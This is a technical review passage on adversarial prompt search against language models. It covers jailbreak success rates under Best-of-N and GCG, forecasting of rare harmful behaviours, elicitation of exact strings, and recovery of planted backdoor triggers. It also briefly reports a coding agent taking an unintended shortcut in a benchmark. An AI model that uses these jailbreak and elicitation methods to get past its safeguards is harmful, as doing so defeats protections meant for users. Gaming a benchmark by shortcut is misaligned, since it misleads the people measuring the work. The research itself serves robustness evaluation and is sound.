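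Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 *HarmBench* requests when each was asked once, unaltered. The rate rose to 41% with 100 altered copies of each request and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% and 89% with the same numbers of copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest final rate of the eight models, at 50%. On Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the method reached 52%, while Huang and colleagues' improved gradient attack reached 25%. The two attacks were tested on different lists of requests, but the 52% rate makes it hard to argue that such defences leave only rare, well-hidden prompts that work.

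Random sampling of replies explains only part of the success. On the three text models that Hughes and colleagues highlight, altered copies of a request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the plain request sent 500 times at temperature 1. When they kept the altered copies but removed the randomness from the replies, success on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. On most models, altering the prompt is therefore enough to elicit harmful answers without random sampling, and many altered prompts make a harmful answer the most probable one.

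Other Best-of-N successes were partly luck. When Hughes and colleagues resampled successful text prompts at temperature 1, about 30% of the new replies were harmful on average. A suffix that works under greedy decoding gives the same reply every time, so a Best-of-N success is a weaker result than a GCG success.

Requests that were hard to break on one model tended to be hard on others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many copies it took to break each one, and the rankings for different models typically had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. The correlation was only 0.3 to 0.5 for the model with circuit breakers. Some requests are therefore easy to break on almost any model, and an average over requests depends heavily on how many of these the list contains.

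These experiments measure the density of working prompts only near a meaningful request. Every altered copy is still readable and makes the same request, whereas a random string of tokens would contain no request. Small changes to the wording often turn a refusal into an answer, but the experiments don't measure what share of all possible prompts, or of all 20-token suffixes, would work.

### How success grows with the number of samples

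If $p_b$ is the chance that one altered copy of request $b$ succeeds, the expected success rate after $N$ copies of each of $P$ requests is

$$\text{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{b=1}^{P}(1-p_b)^N.$$

If all requests were equally hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 41% success rate after 100 copies would mean a chance of about 0.53% per copy, and the rate would reach 99.5% after 1,000 copies. It was only 78% after 10,000, so the requests must differ widely in density. Some probably succeed on one copy in a few dozen, while a request that fails on all 10,000 copies has, with 95% confidence, a density below about 3 in 10,000.

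Hughes and colleagues describe this slow growth with a power law,

$$-\log\text{ASR}(N)=aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now constants fitted to each model. Claude's figures at 100 and 10,000 copies give $b\approx0.28$. Each hundredfold increase in $N$ then cuts the left-hand side to a little over a quarter of its value, so that a million copies would bring the rate from 78% to about 93%. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 copies and predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points on text. At GCG's budget of 256,000, the curve gives about 90% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though this goes 25 times beyond the data.

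The fit has a consistent flaw, which is that it predicts too little success on models where the final rate is high. GPT-4o's curve also bends in the direction of faster growth than a power law allows. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the law on these grounds and offers an alternative. Biroli assumes that the logarithm of $p_b$ follows a bell curve across requests. The fraction of requests still unbroken then falls as $N^{-\nu}$, with an exponent $\nu$ that keeps growing with $N$. (When nearly every request has succeeded, $-\log\text{ASR}$ is almost equal to the unbroken fraction, so the two descriptions can be compared.)

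In Biroli's data from 400 AdvBench prompts, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at $N=2$ to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 samples, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli fitted the model to 100 altered copies of each prompt, with 300 replies sampled for each copy, then predicted the unbroken fraction in a separate run with up to 10,000 copies and one reply to each. Across two Qwen2.5 models and three ways of labelling harmful replies, the predictions were off by 0.02 to 0.09 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, where 1 means a factor of ten, compared with 0.15 to 1.30 for a power law.

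Other researchers had reported that success eventually speeds up to exponential growth. Biroli attributes this to the length of the list of requests. Once only the hardest request remains, the formula above has a single term, which always shrinks exponentially. A longer list delays the speedup.

The fitted bell curves show how much densities can vary between requests, even on one model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the median request succeeds on about 1.2% of samples, a request one standard deviation harder on about 0.2%, and one two standard deviations harder on about 0.04%. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the corresponding rates are 4.6%, 2.7% and 1.5%. The medians mean little, because Biroli tuned the amount of noise so that the typical rate would fall between 1% and 5%. Most of the experiments added the noise to the model's embedding vectors, which no user can do by typing, although Biroli found the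 same pattern with character changes.

The choice of judge can also change the measured density about fifteenfold. On the same replies, one automatic judge flagged 4.4% as harmful and another 0.3%. In a human audit of 500 replies, only 14% of the first judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the second's. Under the stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful reply in 10,000 samples.

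Both descriptions imply that working prompts are dense enough near many requests for blind sampling to find them, while a tail of requests is much harder. The Best-of-N results strongly favour the explanation that working prompts are common for the easier requests, but they don't provide evidence about the tail. As Biroli notes, the model also doesn't cover searches like GCG, in which each attempt builds on the last.

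### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A developer may care less about the average request than about the prompt most likely to elicit a given behaviour among the many that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how effective that prompt will be from a much smaller test. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply sampled from the model shows the behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test can still have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour.

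They convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the share of queries above a high score often follows a simple rule:

$$\log\Pr[\psi_i>\psi]\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $a$ is a negative number. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the best of $n$ queries, they set the share to $1/n$ and solve for $\psi$.

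Suppose the best query in 100 has a probability of about 2 in a billion, so that $-\log p=20$, and the best in 1,000 has about 5 in 100,000, so that $-\log p=10$. The rule then halves $-\log p$ with each tenfold increase in queries, so the best query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.7%, and the best in 100,000 about 8%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have found no harmful reply, but the forecast would still show a risk at larger numbers of queries.

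Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, without seeing how the target model responded. Most experiments measured the probability that the target model would write one specific harmful sentence, because a single run through the model is enough to compute it. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

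This result fits both the idea that working prompts are common and the idea that they can be approached gradually. The queries vary smoothly from almost ineffective to fairly effective, and someone who draws enough of them, with no feedback, will eventually draw a good one. But the forecast works only if the very best queries continue the trend of the good ones. If a model's behaviour depended on a hash of the prompt, every query without the right hash would look equally ineffective, and the line fitted to the top ten would not predict the few that work. The fit is also noisy because it uses only ten points, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

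### Measuring densities too low to sample

The experiments that remove the loss show high densities around readable requests. Learning what guided search can do when densities are actually low requires cases where the true density is known, such as the rare target tokens in Wu and Hilton's experiments on one-, two- and four-layer transformers.

Both of their guided methods use importance sampling, but they differ in how they build the distribution $q$ that favours the target. The independent-token method works as follows:

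1. Start with the original distribution, in which the token at each position is drawn separately.
2. Draw 256 inputs and compute, for every position and token, the gradient of the model's score for the target. Average the results over the inputs.
3. Make tokens with high averages more likely, according to $q_i(x)\propto p_i(x)\,e^{s_i(x)/T}$, where $s_i(x)$ is the average for token $x$ at position $i$ and $T$ controls how strongly the scores count.
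4. Draw the next 256 inputs from the new distribution, update the averages, and repeat, for 256 rounds in all.
5. Give each input that produced the target the weight $p/q$ and every other input zero, and average over all of them.

The random-walk method proposes changes much as GCG does. It starts from a random input and, at each step, picks a position and uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token. It accepts or rejects the proposal with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, the walk visits each input $x$ in proportion to $p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the target on the whole input. Knowing these proportions makes the correction possible. Unlike GCG, the walk can keep its current input when a proposal looks bad. The method discards the early steps, which still depend on the starting point.

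Wu and Hilton report average squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. The table converts these into the factor by which a typical estimate was off after they applied a correction curve fitted for each method. In this range, plain sampling could do no better than a constant guess.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Independent tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
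| Random walk with GCG's moves | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The independent-token method gets worse as the models grow, while the random walk keeps working well. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The smallest model is closer to the additive artificial landscape, but even in the four-layer model the loss usefully guides a step-by-step search.

This is the cleanest evidence for the account in which working inputs are rare but easy to approach. The densities are known and far too low for blind sampling with the same budget, yet the guided methods find working inputs often enough to estimate those densities. But the evidence comes from very small models with single-token outputs and no safety training, so it doesn't show whether refused behaviours in a large chat model have densities this low. For some targets, the guided methods also never found a working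 input and returned an estimate of zero.

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate density without finding a working input. They recorded the model's final internal activations on 65,536 random inputs and split each one into two uncorrelated parts. Treating the parts as independent, they combined every first part with every second part to get about 4.3 billion artificial activations, then counted how many would lead the model to write the target. A typical estimate was off by a factor of 7 on the one-layer model and 9 on the larger two. These errors are larger than those of either guided method, but the approach doesn't depend on a search succeeding, so a better version might work on models like the hash example, where guided search has nothing to follow.

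## Making models produce ordinary text

Most of the attacks on chat models described so far tried to undo a refusal. This may be unusually easy, since safety training mostly changes the opening words of a reply and leaves the rest of the refused answer intact. Ordinary text is a better test of whether the search works in general, because a model has no particular tendency to write a given sentence from a company email, even though no developer has trained it to avoid that sentence.

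### One next token

Bhargava and colleagues put the prompt before a fixed Wikipedia passage $x_0$. If the passage were "The Moon orbits", they would look for a few tokens to put in front of it that make "Mars" the most probable next token.

Write $\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)$ for the set of outputs reachable from that passage with at most $k$ prompt tokens. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of passages and targets if

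$$\Pr_{(x_0,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[y\notin\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)]\le\epsilon.$$

In words, for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets, no prompt of $k$ tokens or fewer makes the model produce the target. A search can only give an upper estimate of the fraction of targets with no such prompt, because it may miss prompts that work.

The search first built prompts of one to three tokens. It ran every token in the vocabulary through the model, kept the one that made the target most probable, and then tried every token in front of that one. This is exhaustive for a single token, so a failure proves that no one-token prompt works. At lengths of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, the search switched to GCG, with 34 steps of 768 candidates. If no length worked, the search used about 300,000 evaluations per target on Falcon-7B, which has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. That is slightly more than GCG's original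 budget, but each of the four longer lengths got only about 26,000 evaluations.

The table gives the percentage of targets for which the search found a prompt. None of the three models is a chat model.

| Target token | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that came next in the passage | 97.2 | 98.6 | 97.0 |
| One of the 75 that the model ranked likeliest | 89.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
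| Any token, drawn evenly from the vocabulary | 46.4 | not tested | not tested |

In the first two rows, the share of targets that the search could not reach fell by a roughly constant factor with each token added to the prompt. The loss before the search was a poor predictor of the prompt length needed, since targets with a low loss never needed a long prompt but those with a high loss needed anywhere from one to ten tokens. Among the evenly drawn targets that the search reached, the required length hardly depended on where the model had ranked the token. Four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely.

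The team's theorem about a single attention layer limits the reachable set from the other side. The layer's output is the sum of a part that comes from the passage and a part that comes from the prompt. Let $d$ be the size of the component of the passage's part that points away from the desired output. No prompt of $k$ tokens can cancel it if

$$d>k\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the largest size that a token's vector may have. The right-hand side grows with $k$, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs as prompts get longer, as *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, also notes.

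Producing a single next token is a weak test of elicitation. Falcon-7B has about 65,000 possible next tokens and roughly $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prompts, so there are far more prompts than targets. The model also usually assigns a fairly high probability already to the token that came next in a Wikipedia passage. And the experiment checks only that one token, whereas a prompt that elicits a sentence has to steer every later prediction too.

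### Whole sentences

In *Talking Nonsense*, Valeriia Cherepanova and James Zou used whole sentences as targets, 200 from each of four sources: the openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the first sentences of corporate emails, and the harmful strings in AdvBench. For each target, they used GCG to search for a 20-token message to serve as the user's entire turn. A search succeeded if the model's reply under greedy decoding contained the target word for word. The table gives the success rates in percent.

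| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

The harmful strings were the easiest targets on all four models, although developers had trained the Llama models to avoid such text. The two 7B results are close to the 88% and 57% from the original GCG experiments. The same search often works on harmless sentences, so the 2023 successes on exact strings don't seem to depend on the text being forbidden.

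Cherepanova and Zou did see an effect of safety training when they gave the models a plain instruction to repeat the target. On Llama 2 7B, the average loss per token after this instruction was 1.9 for Wikipedia sentences and 2.5 for harmful strings. After the gibberish messages, harmful strings had the lower loss, at 0.48 compared with 0.60 for Wikipedia sentences. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that the models' training may not cover inputs so unlike ordinary language. The lower losses after gibberish don't show that gibberish elicits the target better than a plain request, because a chat model may write a pleasantry before it repeats a sentence, which raises the loss even though the reply contains the target.

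Some failures were near misses. In one, Vicuna described the right album but credited it to the wrong Russian band. When Cherepanova and Zou counted replies very close in meaning to the target as successes, Vicuna 7B's success rate on Wikipedia text rose from 66% to 80%. A tester who needs only the content would therefore find the task much easier than a tester who needs the exact words.

The success rate fell sharply as targets got longer. For targets of up to ten tokens, it was 91% on Vicuna 7B and 71% on Llama 2 7B. For targets longer than 22 tokens, it was below 20% on Vicuna and below 10% on Llama 2. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the message mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, because the model predicts each later token partly from what it has already written. Lengthening the message from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia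 sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

A 20-token message has room for a short target and an instruction to repeat it, so this kind of prompt would probably work for many of the short targets, but GCG rarely found one. The optimised messages shared about two tokens with their target on average, and sharing more didn't make success significantly more likely. Messages aimed at Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments of the word "Wikipedia", which appears in none of the targets. The search apparently found ways to make the model write the right kind of text, along with a few hints about its content, so the same sentence can have at least two very different kinds of working prompt.

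Deleting or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the working messages, and changing two or more broke over 90%. But such fragile messages can still have many working neighbours. If only one in ten of the 640,000 possible single-token swaps left a message working, it would have 64,000 working neighbours. For random messages, the corresponding share is presumably close to zero. Working messages come in clusters, which somewhat helps a search that changes one token at a time, since it doesn't have to find one exact string.

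### The shortest prompt that works

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, asked how short a prompt can be and still make a model write a given string. They wanted a definition of memorisation that courts could use in copyright disputes. For a model $M$ and a string $y$, they define the ratio

$$\text{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},\qquad x^*=\arg\min_x |x|\ \text{ such that } M(x)=y,$$

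where $|\cdot|$ counts tokens and $M(x)$ is the output under greedy decoding. If the shortest prompt for a 12-token sentence has four tokens, the ratio is 3. They count a training string as memorised when the ratio is above 1, on the grounds that a short prompt can't contain the whole string, so the model's weights must hold some of it.

The program starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. After a success, it tries again with one token fewer. After a failure, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. The length it reports is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the ratio computed from it is a lower bound.

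The experiments used the Pythia models because their training data is public. On the version with 1.4 billion parameters, the search found a prompt shorter than the text for 47% of 100 famous quotations, and the average ratio of text length to prompt length was 1.17. When a chatbot had paraphrased the quotations, these figures fell to 11% and 0.68. For news sentences published after the models' training, and for random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, the search never found a prompt shorter than the target. Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data had an average ratio between those of the famous quotations and the news sentences. The search found shorter prompts for some of these Wikipedia sentences, mainly formulaic ones that appear in many places online.

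The result for random strings follows almost entirely from counting, since there are far too few short prompts for each string to have its own. The result for news sentences is more informative. If there are about 20 sensible continuations at any point, as assumed earlier, counting would allow a prompt less than a third as long as the sentence, but the search didn't find one even one token shorter.

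Schwarzschild and colleagues reported that GCG can elicit any output when the prompt may be longer than the target. They repeated the experiment with random swaps in place of the gradient. This search did slightly worse but gave the same ranking of the four kinds of text, so the ranking doesn't come from gradients being more useful for some texts than others.

Memorised text can be very easy to elicit. Adding two tokens to a message that asked for a famous quotation was enough to make Llama 2 7B Chat write one particular 16-word quotation. A system prompt telling the model to withhold famous quotations blocked this message, but a new search found another short addition that worked. Much as with a refused request, the search only has to get the model to start the quotation, which the model can then complete from memory.

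### Cost against length and improbability

These results suggest a rough curve. Suppose a target has $T$ tokens and an average loss of $\ell$ per token before the search starts, and the prompt has $k$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$. The total loss that the search must remove is about $T\ell$, and the logarithm of the number of possible prompts is $k\ln V$. The ratio

$$r=\frac{T\ell}{k\ln V}$$

then measures how much the target asks of the prompt. Above $r=1$, there are more texts as probable as the target than there are prompts, so most of them must be out of reach. The table applies this to the 20-token messages on Llama 2 7B. It assumes a loss of 3 per token for ordinary sentences, which is the natural logarithm of 20, and the maximum for evenly drawn random tokens, about 10.4.

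| Target | $T\ell$ | $r$ | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence of 10 tokens | 30 | 0.14 | 71% for targets of up to 10 tokens |
| Sentence of 22 tokens | 66 | 0.32 | below 10% for longer targets |
| Random string of 10 tokens | 104 | 0.50 | below 3% for random strings of various lengths |

The news sentences on Pythia give a similar threshold. The search found no prompt shorter than the sentence, and a prompt of equal length has a ratio of about 0.28, given Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens and an assumed loss of 3. GCG therefore mostly stopped working at a ratio of around 0.3 in both experiments, although the counting argument allows prompts to exist up to a ratio of 1. The models may respond too coarsely to gibberish for the remaining prompts to exist, or the search may have missed them. The agreement between the experiments could be partly luck, since the loss of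 3 is a guess and the experiments used different models and budgets.

Testing the same targets on two versions of a model gives cleaner evidence that improbable text is harder to elicit. Other researchers had fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou ran the same search for 60 facts from the books on the model before and after this training. The facts' average perplexity, apparently on a logarithmic scale, rose from 3.19 to 4.28 while their length stayed the same, and the success rate fell from 66% to 36%. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a smaller drop, from 57% to 50%, with a different kind of prompt search, so the size of the effect depends on the method.

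The curve describes averages over kinds of text but predicts individual targets poorly. Cherepanova and Zou found no clear relation between perplexity and success for individual sentences, only for the averages of each source. Bhargava and colleagues similarly struggled to predict prompt length from the starting loss of a single token. Something else about a target must affect how easily a search reaches it, perhaps how its words relate to the kinds of text the model has seen.

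All these success rates are lower bounds on what is reachable, and they give little information about how many evaluations each success took. Schwarzschild and colleagues report running times for small models, where the search took a few minutes for a highly compressible string and up to about ten hours when it had to try very long prompts.

Gradient-guided suffix search easily elicits short, plausible sentences, whether or not developers have trained the model to refuse them, as one would expect if following the gradient generally leads to working prompts. But the search mostly fails on long sentences and random strings, which fits the explanation that it succeeds because its targets are easy. The exact strings in the 2023 tests were probably easy to elicit because they were short and fluent.

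### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Later studies include newer models but vary the prompt in other ways. *GenCtrl* (2026) tests control through ordinary dialogue, on models including Alibaba's Qwen3 family. With five examples in the conversation, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave an even or odd number on request every time. Control over average word length improved with model size up to 14 billion parameters, with a sudden jump at 4 billion, but remained far from perfect. These tests used plain requests, and a token search might do better.

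*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains one language model to write prompts for another, rewarding prompts that make a target string more probable. The method also applies to strings that the target model didn't write. Most of the computation goes into training, after which each new target should need much less. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) studies the related task of recovering the exact input behind a known output. On GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, this became harder with longer inputs, "but not exponentially so".

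*Spurious Prompts* (2026) uses broader targets, which many different outputs can satisfy. It searches for prompts on unrelated subjects that don't mention the target behaviour but make a model choose the first answer to a multiple-choice question, or give even or prime numbers as answers to mathematical problems. The search found such prompts for models of several families and sizes using only the models' outputs, so it needed no gradients, probabilities or loss for behaviours this broad.

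## Tests where a working prompt is known in advance

Experimenters can test a search on cases where they already know a working prompt exists, so a failure means the search missed it. The share of these cases that the search solves indicates how much weight to give its failures elsewhere.

### Cases built by brute force

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions to find out whether weak searches could explain their poor results on Vicuna. Even brute force may fail to find a prompt for a target chosen in advance, so they worked backwards. They put up to a million random token strings in front of each of a set of Wikipedia passages and recorded how GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continued the passage. They kept only passages with very few different continuations and made the rarest one the target. For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack",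 but putting "The first name [" in front would probably make it close the bracket instead. Because the target had appeared during this process, at least one random string was already known to produce it.

They fixed the target's probability at one in a million and varied the length of the string from 2 to 20 tokens. They tried GBDA and a stronger search called ARCA, which ranks replacement tokens by an approximation and tests the best ones exactly, much as GCG does. The searches could use more tokens than the brute-force string had. The table gives the percentage of cases solved.

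| Length allowed, relative to the brute-force string | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 times | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 times | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 times | 30.6 | 9.5 |

ARCA missed 88.9% of the cases at the original length and 69.4% at ten times that length. If one random string in a million works, 256,000 random draws would find one about 23% of the time, which is about twice ARCA's success rate at the original length. ARCA may have tested fewer strings, but using the loss gave it no large advantage here.

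The same search, ARCA, had done much better on a different task, making GPT-2 write a chosen toxic phrase 67% of the time with 30 tokens placed before a question. A high success rate on one list of targets therefore doesn't show that a search would find most of the working prompts that exist.

The pass rate on known cases makes it possible to say how much a failure proves. Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that a working prompt exists, and let $s$ be the chance that the search finds one if it does. After a failure, the probability that a working prompt exists is

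$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s)+(1-q)}.$$

If a tester starts at $q=0.5$ and a search with ARCA's pass rate of 11.1% fails, the probability falls only to 47%. If the search solves 99% of known cases, a failure lowers it to 1%.

By this calculation, ARCA's failures on Vicuna were almost no evidence that the model was robust. GCG later succeeded on the same model, which supports this conclusion, though the targets and set-ups differed.

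Carlini and colleagues also tested four models that accept images, and by adjusting an image they made all four write toxic text every time. An image enters the model as continuous numbers, so this result doesn't show that some string of tokens would do the same. They based their conjecture about better text searches on this result and the missed test cases.

Brute force can only supply test cases in which working strings are common enough to turn up in about a million draws, so the pass rates don't measure how well a search does when working prompts are much rarer. The brute-force step was also practical only on small models because of the compute it took, so a tester has to assume that the pass rate on GPT-2 is informative about a larger model.

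### Random targets that the model could repeat

A test can cover much rarer prompts if the experimenter can work out a solution by reasoning. Suppose the target is a string of ten random tokens and the search controls 15 tokens. That is enough to write out the target and ask the model to repeat it. A person would think of this suffix at once, but brute force would never find it, because fewer than one in $10^{50}$ of the possible 15-token suffixes contain the target.

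*Claudini* (2026) uses this set-up to compare search methods on Qwen-2.5-7B. The message contained only the suffix, and each search could use up to $10^{17}$ operations per target. By the paper's formula for counting operations, that allows at most about 300,000 candidate suffixes, which is close to GCG's original limit. The researchers compared 33 published methods and ran an automatic tuning program on 25 of them, trying 100 settings for each. They then gave AI coding agents the published methods and results and asked them to write better search programs. The agents never saw the targets used for the final scores.

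The paper's general formula for the loss is a sum over the target's tokens, but the reported values are almost certainly averages per token. The published algorithm takes a mean, and the worst methods score between 12 and 18 on this model. A uniform guess over Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens would score 11.9 as an average, but about 119 as a sum over ten tokens. The probabilities below treat the reported values as averages and are for a target with exactly the average loss.

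| Search on Qwen-2.5-7B | Loss per token | Probability per token | Probability of all ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method, original settings | 4.02 | 1.8% | $3.5\times10^{-18}$ |
| The same method after tuning | 2.45 | 8.6% | $2.3\times10^{-11}$ |
| Program written by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 77% | 7% |
| Program that starts from the target itself | 0.04 | 96% | 67% |

The last row comes from an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Within eight attempts, it found that the suffix was longer than the target and put the target into the starting suffix. No other agent did this. The researchers wanted better search methods, so they considered this an unintended shortcut and told the agent to stop using it. But this run is the most useful one in the experiment for determining whether a working prompt exists, because it confirms that 15 tokens are enough to make these strings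 very likely.

Every other search therefore missed a working prompt that existed. GCG with its original settings only got the loss down to 7.62. A suffix that contains just one or two of the ten target tokens probably does little to make the model copy them, so there may be no gradual route to the repetition prompt. The searches had to find some other suffix, and the better ones came close.

Lowering the loss from 2.45 to 0.26 makes the whole target about three billion times more probable. The model, suffix length and computing budget stayed the same, so the loss of 2.45 reached by tuning 25 published methods mainly reflected the limits of those methods. Someone who had stopped there could easily have concluded that Qwen resists being steered towards random text.

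Most of the better program's parts came from two published techniques. The first, ADC, adjusts a blend of tokens at each position and gradually sharpens it into single tokens. The second changes how the gradient passes back through the model's layers, giving more weight to the part that skips a layer. On its own, ADC had scored 8.62, worse than plain GCG. An agent running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, independently found nearly the same combination and reached 0.24. If recombining known parts can change the result this much, a tester can't assume that today's best search is close to the best possible one.

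The gain doesn't hold for every model. On Llama-2-7B, the best tuned method was GCG, with a loss of 3.05, and no agent-written program got below 3.97. Asking for repetition presumably works there too, so these searches were probably also failing a solvable test. On Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, ADC reached 0.27 with its original settings. A search's pass rate on one model is therefore a poor guide to its pass rate on another.

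In earlier results, GCG mostly stopped working on ordinary sentences once the ratio $r$, which compares a target's improbability with the number of possible prompts, reached about 0.3. Here, a target of ten random tokens and a 15-token suffix give a ratio of 0.67, and the best programs still made such targets fairly likely. At least on Qwen, the earlier threshold seems to come partly from limits of the search, not only from a lack of working prompts.

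### Planted triggers

Someone can also guarantee that a working prompt exists by training the model to respond to it. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested whether participants could find such a prompt. According to the organisers' description, NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, the competition aimed to improve methods for detecting hidden functionality in language models.

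The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to respond to secret trigger phrases with specific harmful strings. Each model had 100 such strings, with ten triggers for each (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). Participants received all 100 strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. In the running example, they would know that ten particular phrases made the model write "The Moon orbits Mars." and would have to find them.

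The organisers scored two things. The forcing score measured how closely the model's greedy output matched the target string when a participant's proposed trigger came first. The recovery score measured how closely the proposals matched the planted phrases:

$$R(t)=\frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a\in A_t}\max_{g\in G_t}\text{BLEU}(g,a).$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of planted triggers for the target string $t$, $G_t$ is the set of proposals, and BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much two texts overlap in short word sequences. The table gives results on the smaller model.

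| Method | Forcing the hidden string | Recovering the planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | not scored | 0.14–0.17 |

The winners of the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition could make the model write essentially every hidden string, but their guesses resembled the planted phrases no more than random sentences did. Their own account, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), reports that no participant scored above 17% on recovering the planted phrases. According to Maloyan and colleagues, most participants scored close to 100% on making the model write the hidden strings, and even simple searches that mutate prompts without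 using gradients could achieve this.

The gap between the two versions of GCG supports the same conclusion as the random targets. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches, and the published GCG code scored 0.068. Ten working prompts existed for every string, so a tester who relied on that code would have missed nearly all the hidden behaviour. The winners used the same basic search but changed its objective and tuned its settings. The tuning alone cut the average time per string from 120 seconds to 17.

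The new objective concentrates on the target's least likely tokens, since greedy decoding goes wrong as soon as one token fails. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ target tokens, the search minimises

$$\frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\omega\ell_i}\right),$$

which approaches the largest single loss as the constant $\omega$ grows. Suppose that one suffix gives five tokens losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0, and another gives all five a loss of 0.8. The ordinary loss prefers the first suffix, at 3.4 against 4.0. But the first gives its last token a probability of only 5%, so greedy decoding will almost certainly write something else there. The second gives every token about 45% and will probably produce the whole target. With a large enough $\omega$, the new objective prefers the second suffix.

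### Why other prompts work too

A huge number of prompts can produce the same string as a planted phrase. Pythia's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, and the organisers planted only ten for each target. GCG can often make a model write a short sentence even when nobody planted a phrase for it, so there is no reason to expect that only the planted phrases work.

Fine-tuning also probably makes the hidden strings easier to elicit with many different prompts. It teaches the model to write a string after ten unrelated phrases, but leaves its behaviour on most other inputs unspecified. Straznickas and colleagues found a sign of this when they searched for a trigger for one string. Starting from the known trigger for a different string was much faster than starting from random text, and sometimes took only one to three steps. They speculate that training had linked the planted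 behaviours, but they didn't establish how.

When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the smaller model's planted phrases, the search kept only about a third of them. For the rest, it found a nearby prompt that made the hidden string more likely. In an earlier version of the model, released for practice, it kept only 5.5%. A search that minimises the loss will therefore tend to move away from a planted phrase even if it finds one. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, and none singled out the planted phrases. It may not be possible to tell from how well a phrase works whether it was planted.

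*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) later reported the same problem with a different type of planted behaviour, in models trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger word is present. Other words that the researchers chose also elicited harmful replies, and the position of the word in the prompt made little difference. The models may have learned a vague version of the trigger, or the training may have weakened their refusals in general. In either case, finding a word that works doesn't identify the planted trigger.

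*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which revisits the challenge, reports a best recovery score only 0.027 above random guessing. It hypothesizes that the gap between forcing and recovery grows with model size because more weights offer more ways to store a trigger that looks like normal behaviour.

### Using a search to show that a behaviour is absent

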